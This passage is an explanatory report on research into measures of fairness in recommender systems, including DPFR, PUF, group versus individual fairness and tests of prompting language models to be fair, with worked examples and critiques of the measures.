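The first bracket is the same for every recommender, so the ranking depends only on $r+f$, as it does with averaging. The 2026 study found perfect agreement between the two on all the real lists. On those lists, DPFR differs from averaging only because straight-line distance penalises one large gap more than two moderate ones. That preference is reasonable, but it is a value judgement that does not follow from the frontier. The authors rejected Chebyshev distance because it depends only on the larger gap, and cosine distance because it can rate scores of 0.99 and 0.99 no better than 0 and 0.

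The choice of $\alpha$ is a more visible value judgement. The study varied it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. For music, a higher $\alpha$ brought DPFR closer to the fairness scores and further from the relevance scores. It had little effect for beauty products, videos and jokes. For videos and jokes, under most pairs of scores, some possible lists are almost perfectly fair and relevant, so the frontier is short and there is little to trade off. The study also corrects the 2025 paper's statement that only relevance counts at $\alpha$ = 0, since fairness still contributes to the distance.

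The group offers two ways to choose the balance between relevance and fairness. An evaluator can look for the $\alpha$ at which DPFR agrees about equally with the relevance score and the fairness score, which on music and films was most often between 0.3 and 0.4. This method depends on which recommenders are compared, so adding another could change the target. It also gives no reason to think that the balance is right for job applicants or musicians. The evaluator can instead set a requirement, such as an NDCG of at least 0.8, and use the fairest point on the frontier that meets it, without choosing $\alpha$. People can debate such a requirement openly, although the best recommender in these experiments reached an NDCG of only 0.525.

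DPFR also needs relevance labels, since the algorithm builds its first lists from items that users are known to like. If the data omit many of the items that a user would enjoy, the frontier will be in the wrong place. The group argues that DPFR's robustness depends largely on the scores it combines. Earlier research found that precision is the measure most robust to missing data, but the group knows of no similar test for measures of fairness to individual items.

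Computing time is easier to deal with. Computing the full frontier took about half a minute for the beauty products, 76 minutes for the larger film dataset and 14 hours for the jokes, which had 62,000 test users. An evaluator needs to do this only once to compare any number of recommenders on the same data. Calculating the scores at just 12 points along the frontier cut the time to under three minutes for the larger film dataset, but only to nine hours for the jokes. It gave nearly the same rankings as the full frontier (τ of at least 0.95 on every dataset).

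### PUF: counting gaps between similar users

Most older measures of fairness to individual users don't account for how similar the users are. The standard deviation and the Gini index measure only how unequally effective users' lists are, and envy-based measures estimate how much a user would gain from having someone else's list. A measure called UF does account for similarity, but it compares only the items that similar users receive, not whether the users like them. Rampisela explains in the thesis that UF would give a poor score if two similar users got different items, even if both were happy with them. UF would also rate identical lists for two similar users as fair, even if only one of them liked the recommendations.

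*Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* introduced PUF to cover both aspects. For $m$ users, where $S(u)$ is the effectiveness of user $u$'s list and similarity ranges from 0 to 1,

$$\text{PUF}=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{u<u'}\text{sim}(u,u')\,|S(u)-S(u')|$$

This is the average gap in effectiveness across all pairs of users, with each gap multiplied by the pair's similarity. Lower is fairer. (The formula as printed in the paper counts each pair twice, so two users could get a score of 2.)

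Suppose Anna and Ben each get lists with an effectiveness of 0.8, and Clara's list scores 0.2. If Anna and Ben have a similarity of 0.9 and the other two pairs have 0.1, PUF is (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6)/3, or 0.04. If Anna and Clara are the similar pair instead, PUF rises to (0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6)/3, or 0.20, because Clara now does much worse than someone with almost the same tastes. The standard deviation is 0.28 in both cases, because nobody's list has changed.

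### How PUF performed

The group tested PUF with seven recommenders on four datasets of music, videos and films. Standard deviation ranked the recommenders most similarly to PUF, with τ of at least 0.62, but most of its rankings were not close enough to count as equivalent. UF's rankings had little relation to PUF's on three datasets and were partly reversed on the fourth (τ of −0.52).

In another test, every user started with the most relevant list possible, and the group then replaced these with irrelevant lists for 10% of users at a time. Unfairness should be greatest when half the users have irrelevant lists and disappear when everyone does. PUF and the standard deviation followed this pattern. The Gini index indicated more unfairness as more users got irrelevant lists, and UF hardly changed.

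The authors then held the effectiveness scores fixed and varied only which users were similar. PUF was close to 0 when the most similar pairs of users had the smallest gaps in effectiveness, and just under 0.2 when they had the largest. UF stayed at about 0.8 in both cases. PUF thus behaved as its formula implies, but because the similarities were artificial, we can't tell from this test whether it captures what users would consider unfair.

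PUF took 3 to 36 seconds to compute per recommender, while UF and the envy-based measures took about 4 to 34 minutes. Standard deviation took a few hundredths of a second at most.

PUF has a problem of scale that the group had found in other measures. The paper gives its range as 0 to 1, but PUF cannot reach 1 when there are many users. The average gap between users is greatest when half have perfect lists and half have worthless ones. Only about half of all pairs then differ, so PUF would be about 0.5 even if the users were otherwise identical. Real scores can be far lower, because most users have little in common. On the videos, PUF based on NDCG and cosine similarity was between 0.0001 and 0.0003 for all seven recommenders. The paper criticises an envy-based measure, Mean Max Envy, for its tiny scores, but its scores on this dataset were higher than PUF's, at 0.0003 to 0.0014.

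A low PUF can also mean that a recommender serves everyone badly. On the video dataset, the fairest recommender by PUF was ItemKNN, which had the lowest NDCG of the seven (0.009, against 0.038 for the best). On every dataset except music, PUF ranked the recommenders in nearly the opposite order to the effectiveness scores, with τ of −0.71 or lower. Anyone using PUF to choose a recommender would therefore also need an effectiveness score.

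The hardest question is how to decide whether two users are similar, and the group acknowledges that there is no single correct answer. They tested two methods based on past interactions, cosine similarity and Jaccard similarity, and the recommenders ranked equivalently under both. Jaccard similarity is the number of items that both users chose divided by the number that either chose. Two jazz fans who have never played the same album therefore have a Jaccard similarity of 0, so PUF would ignore any gap between them. The group also tried including item features such as genre, which could make the two fans count as similar, and reached similar conclusions about the measures.

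Past behaviour may still be the wrong basis for comparing users, even if the methods agree. The group argues that dissimilar users cannot expect similar treatment, since some people have unusual tastes or have used the system very little. But a new user has few interactions in common with anyone, so PUF gives little weight to the poor recommendations they may receive. If a job site has steered women and men towards different jobs, their histories will differ, and PUF will discount a gap in recommendation quality between them. An evaluator who considers such a gap unfair would have to base similarity on something else, such as qualifications, which the public datasets in these experiments do not contain.

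## What did the group find about gender and other groups, and how was its work received?

Comparing whole groups of users avoids having to decide which individuals are similar. *Stairway to Fairness* is the only paper in the series that compares groups. In it, Lioma and her co-authors found that recommendations that are fair to groups can be very unfair to individuals.

### How group averages hide unequal treatment

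Lioma and her colleagues collected the nine measures previously used to compare two or more groups of users, and added a tenth, the Atkinson index, from research on income inequality. Three of the ten (standard deviation, the Gini index and the Atkinson index) also work for individuals, using each user's effectiveness score instead of group averages. Earlier studies had used different measures for groups and individuals, so a gap between group and individual results could have come from the measures.

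Lioma and her colleagues illustrate the problem with two groups they picked by hand, one of 11 users and one of 901. The average NDCG was 0.546 in the small group and 0.471 in the large one. The Gini index between the groups is (0.546 − 0.471)/(2 × (0.546 + 0.471)), or 0.037, which is close to perfect equality. Across the 912 individuals, the index is 0.446, because both groups contain users with excellent lists and users with poor ones.

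The main experiment used four small open language models from 2024 as recommenders: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, GLM-4 and Ministral. The prompt contained up to ten of a user's past choices, up to ten later choices as examples of good recommendations, and an instruction to recommend ten more items. A second version also described the user, for example as a woman aged 18 to 24 who works as a writer. Each model was run with both prompts, giving eight sets of recommendations per dataset. The researchers also tried two conventional recommenders and report similar results, without giving the figures.

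The table shows the results for GLM-4 without the description of the user. Each group combines all three attributes, and a "match" is a recommended item that appears in the user's held-back data.

| Data | Attributes | Users and groups | Gini between groups | Gini across individuals | Users with no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Gender, age, in work or not | 620 in 12 | 0.130 | 0.705 | 62% |
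| Jobs | Degree, experience, field of study | 523 in 36 | 0.828 | 0.956 | 95% |
| Music | Gender, age, continent | 16,611 in 29 | 0.162 | 0.462 | 34% |

On films and music, recommendations were about equally good across groups but not across individuals. On jobs, nearly everyone got a useless list, partly because the job titles in the data are so specific, such as "Chicago Concierge Manager". Inequality in jobs was high both between groups and between individuals.

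Much of the inequality between individuals comes from users with no match. If 62% of users score 0, the Gini index is at least 0.62 even when everyone else gets equally good lists. Whether this is unfair depends on why those users scored 0, since some may have received films they would have enjoyed but never rated.

The Atkinson index can show how much of the inequality lies within groups, because it splits exactly into two parts:

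$$1-A_{\text{individual}}=(1-A_{\text{between}})(1-A_{\text{within}})$$

For GLM-4 on films, the index was 0.636 across individuals and 0.015 between groups, so almost all the inequality was between people of the same gender, age band and working status.

Fairness between groups got worse as the researchers combined more attributes, and the steps in their charts gave the paper its title. They conclude that evaluators should look at combinations such as older women, not only at single attributes. Chance may explain some of the decline, though, because averages vary more in small groups. The film data include only two women aged 50 or over who were not working, and one of the job groups has a single member.

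No measure of individual fairness consistently ranked the eight sets of recommendations in the same order as a measure of group fairness, so the authors recommend evaluating both. However, on every dataset, the set with the fairest Gini score across individuals also had the fairest Gini score across groups, and the same was true of the Atkinson index. The authors suggest that an evaluator without data on gender or age could therefore use an individual fairness score to estimate which system is fairest to groups. Standard deviation would be a poor choice for this. Across individuals, the recommendations with the lowest NDCG had the fairest standard deviation on all three datasets, because scores that are nearly all 0 hardly vary.

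### The record on gender

*Stairway to Fairness* covers gender for film and music recommendations but not for job recommendations, where unequal treatment could do more harm. Its text and tables report gender only in combination with other attributes, so they do not show whether women or men got better recommendations.

Telling the models a user's attributes usually made little difference. The exception was Ministral on music, where NDCG fell from 0.310 to 0.208 and the Gini index between groups rose from 0.285 to 0.358. The authors suggest that the model's relatively high gender bias, reported by other researchers, may explain this. But the longer prompt also added age and country, so the experiment cannot show which attribute was responsible.

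In June 2026, Lioma's *Publications* page listed no paper devoted to gender bias in web search or language models. Gender appears in Lioma's work mainly as a reason for measuring fairness, as in the example of the job site that steers women towards lower pay. Colleagues at Copenhagen have studied gender bias more directly. In 2021 the University of Copenhagen's *Our computers are sexist towards male and female politicians* described how Isabelle Augenstein and others found that language models tended to link female politicians with looks and family, and male politicians with their work.

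### Asking a language model to be fair

Two of Lioma's co-authors later tested whether users could remove bias by asking the model to. Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (*Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, 2026) gave three small language models the histories of 300 users of a job site and 300 readers of a news site, and asked for five recommendations for each person. The neutral prompt referred to "this user". Other versions replaced those words with "her", "him" or "them", or with a role that suggests an age, such as a college student or a senior citizen. The history stayed the same, so any change in the list came from the pronoun or role.

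The researchers compared an ordinary prompt with three that asked for fairness. One told the model that it was an unbiased recommender, one asked it to reflect on possible biases, and one also named the attribute, gender or age. For each pronoun or role, they measured how much the list overlapped with the neutral one, then subtracted the lowest overlap from the highest to get the gap. If the lists for "him" overlapped by 0.8 on average and those for "her" by 0.6, the gap would be 0.2. The table shows the gaps for job recommendations, where lower is fairer.

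| Attribute and model | Ordinary prompt | Unbiased role | Reflect on bias | Name the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, Gemma 2 | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0.180 |
| Gender, Llama 3.1 | 0.077 | 0.158 | 0.121 | 0.027 |
| Gender, Mistral | 0.106 | 0.158 | 0.129 | 0.080 |
| Age, Gemma 2 | 0.571 | 0.366 | 0.467 | 0.360 |
| Age, Llama 3.1 | 0.504 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 0.191 |
| Age, Mistral | 0.354 | 0.370 | 0.286 | 0.293 |

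Asking the models to be fair usually reduced the age gap but usually widened the gender gap. Only naming gender explicitly narrowed it, and it did so for two of the three models. For news, asking the model to reflect on bias halved the gender gap for Llama (from 0.138 to 0.068) but did not change it for Mistral.

The paper's headline improvement of up to 74% is its best single result. It comes from Llama on jobs, with age roles and the prompt to reflect on bias, and is measured by the standard deviation of the overlaps instead of the gap. The authors report that effectiveness stayed comparable, but one of the fairness prompts cut Llama's effectiveness on jobs from 0.42 to 0.34. The text attributes this drop to the "unbiased role" prompt, but the table headings put it under "reflect on bias", the prompt that produced the 74% improvement.

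Some prompts also made the models overcorrect. When the prompt named gender and referred to the user as "her", the models recommended a disproportionate amount of news about women, such as women's sports and achievements. The lists for "him" and "them" stayed largely the same. A reader with no interest in such stories would get them only because of a pronoun, which is the kind of stereotyping the prompt was meant to prevent.

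A value near 0 on this measure can be misleading, a weakness the Copenhagen group had already found in older fairness scores. The measure captures only whether the lists for different pronouns or roles differ *equally* from the neutral list. On news, the gaps for age were almost 0 because the lists for every role had hardly anything in common with the neutral one. The authors point this out and also report the average overlap.

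*Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, a survey from National Taiwan University (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), raises another objection to tests of this kind. A change in recommendations is not necessarily unfair, because it may reflect a real difference in what people want. This objection is more convincing for the age roles than for the pronouns. A college student and a senior citizen may well want different jobs even if they have clicked on the same adverts, but the pronoun "her" gives no comparable reason to change the recommendations.

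### How other researchers received the work

According to Rampisela, the group's 2023 study of exposure-only measures won the junior category of the Women in RecSys Journal Paper of the Year Award for 2024. The 2024 paper on relevance-aware measures appeared at SIGIR, a leading conference on information retrieval, which accepted 20% of submissions. *Stairway to Fairness* appeared at RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems, which accepted 21%. The Web Conference accepted the DPFR paper for oral presentation, along with others that made up 7.5% of submissions in total. *SIGIR Forum* published Rampisela's own abstract of the thesis, not a review.

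Acceptance and prizes show that reviewers in the field valued the analysis, but not that companies use the measures or that researchers studying fairness in other areas, such as lending or criminal justice, have adopted them.

Other researchers' use of the work is better evidence of its influence. Ma and colleagues cite *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* as evidence that prompting is an unreliable remedy, since its success depends on the model's reasoning ability and on the subject. The contrast between Gemma and Llama supports this. However, the survey's main text cites none of Lioma's own papers, although *Stairway to Fairness* also tests language models as recommenders. Rotar and colleagues cite *Stairway to Fairness* when explaining why they did not require exact matches for job and news titles. However, two of the three wrote that paper with Lioma.

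### One framework instead of many measures

In *A Unifying and General Account of Fairness Measurement in Recommender Systems* (2023), published before any of the Copenhagen papers on fairness, Amigó, Deldjoo and colleagues tried to replace the confusing number of fairness measures with two general formulas. Lioma's group instead examined existing measures one by one and repaired those it could.

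Amigó and colleagues first classified existing measures by five choices: what benefit the system distributes, whether it goes to users or items, how finely to divide them into groups, how the system displays items, and what counts as a fair share. Their first formula, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares each group's actual share of the benefit, $P(x)$, with its fair share, $Q(x)$:

$$D=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

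The score is 0 if every group gets its fair share. The evaluator decides whether a fair share means the same amount for every group, an amount proportional to the group's size, or an amount proportional to how useful its items are. Mutual information, the other formula, measures whether the kind of user affects the kind of item recommended:

$$I=\sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

Suppose a job site has equal numbers of men and women and recommends equally relevant jobs to both. Half of the recommendations are for well-paid jobs, and all of those go to men. Each group gets half of the benefit, so KL divergence is 0. Mutual information is 2 × 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25), or 1, the highest possible score for two equal groups. Mutual information therefore detects the harm in Lioma's pay gap example, which DPFR and PUF would both miss.

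Different choices within the two formulas yield 18 measures. Amigó and colleagues tested them on artificial data, Netflix ratings and records of which academic papers people saved. They found that fairness does not always reduce effectiveness. A perfect recommender, which sorts items by their true usefulness to each user, scored 0 (perfectly fair) when fairness meant exposure in proportion to usefulness. When fairness meant exposure in proportion to the size of each group of items, the same recommender scored 0.141 on the academic papers and 1.816 on Netflix. The trade-off that Lioma's group found when it re-ranked lists also depends on its choice of equal exposure as the goal.

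Researchers using a general framework still need to check individual scores. A recommender that shows everyone the same popular items has a mutual information of 0 for exposure, because exposure doesn't depend on the user, even though most items get no exposure. Amigó and colleagues acknowledge that their five choices focus on groups. Individual fairness requires a somewhat arbitrary judgement of who is similar, as they note, and PUF makes that judgement explicit.

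*Stairway to Fairness* includes a version of KL divergence with a fault of the kind the Copenhagen group looks for in other measures. In the original framework, $P(x)$ is a group's share of the *total* benefit. If every user gets equally good recommendations, each group's share of the benefit matches its share of users, and the score is 0. The formula in Rampisela's thesis uses each group's *average* effectiveness instead, but still compares it with the group's size. With the sizes of the 12 film groups, a recommender that was equally good for every group would score 1.00. Ministral scored 0.87 on those data, which makes it look fairer than a perfectly equal recommender. The paper's main finding does not depend on this measure, because its comparisons between groups and individuals use the Gini index, the Atkinson index and standard deviation.

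### Guidelines for measures of responsible AI

In 2025 Rampisela and colleagues argued that measures of other aspects of responsible AI need the same scrutiny as fairness scores. Developers rely on such measures early in a project, so a faulty score can misdirect the work that follows. Their paper, written for a meeting on AI in science, includes the example of a system that recommends relevant papers to computer scientists but serves researchers in Nordic studies badly because it had less data on their field. They also note that laws such as the EU's AI Act call for responsible AI, while discussions of AI policy often leave out how to measure it. They propose that technical researchers work with social scientists, ethicists, policymakers and users to choose measures and audit them.

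Their guidelines consist of five questions for anyone designing a measure. The table pairs each with an example from the group's work on recommenders.

| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| Do some inputs make the formula break down? | The original entropy measure has no score if any item goes unseen |
| What is the real range of scores, and how should people read them? | In a small catalogue, the Gini index may run only from 0.5 to 0.75 |
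| Which inputs give the best and worst scores? | Nobody knows which lists do so for VoCD |
| How much does the score change when the input changes? | IAA was 0.007 for 16 different sets of lists |
| Does another measure already lead to the same conclusions? | Several exposure-only measures rank recommenders almost identically |

The authors call these questions a bare minimum. All their evidence comes from recommender systems, so the claim that the questions suit AI in general is an argument by analogy, though any numerical score can have an unreachable minimum or fail on some inputs. The questions test whether a score behaves sensibly, not whether the people affected would agree with its definition of fairness. Asking which input gives the best score can still expose a bad definition. The version of KL divergence in *Stairway to Fairness* gives its best score only when average quality rises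 in proportion to group size. The largest film group, with 279 users, would therefore need recommendations about 140 times as good as those for the group of two.
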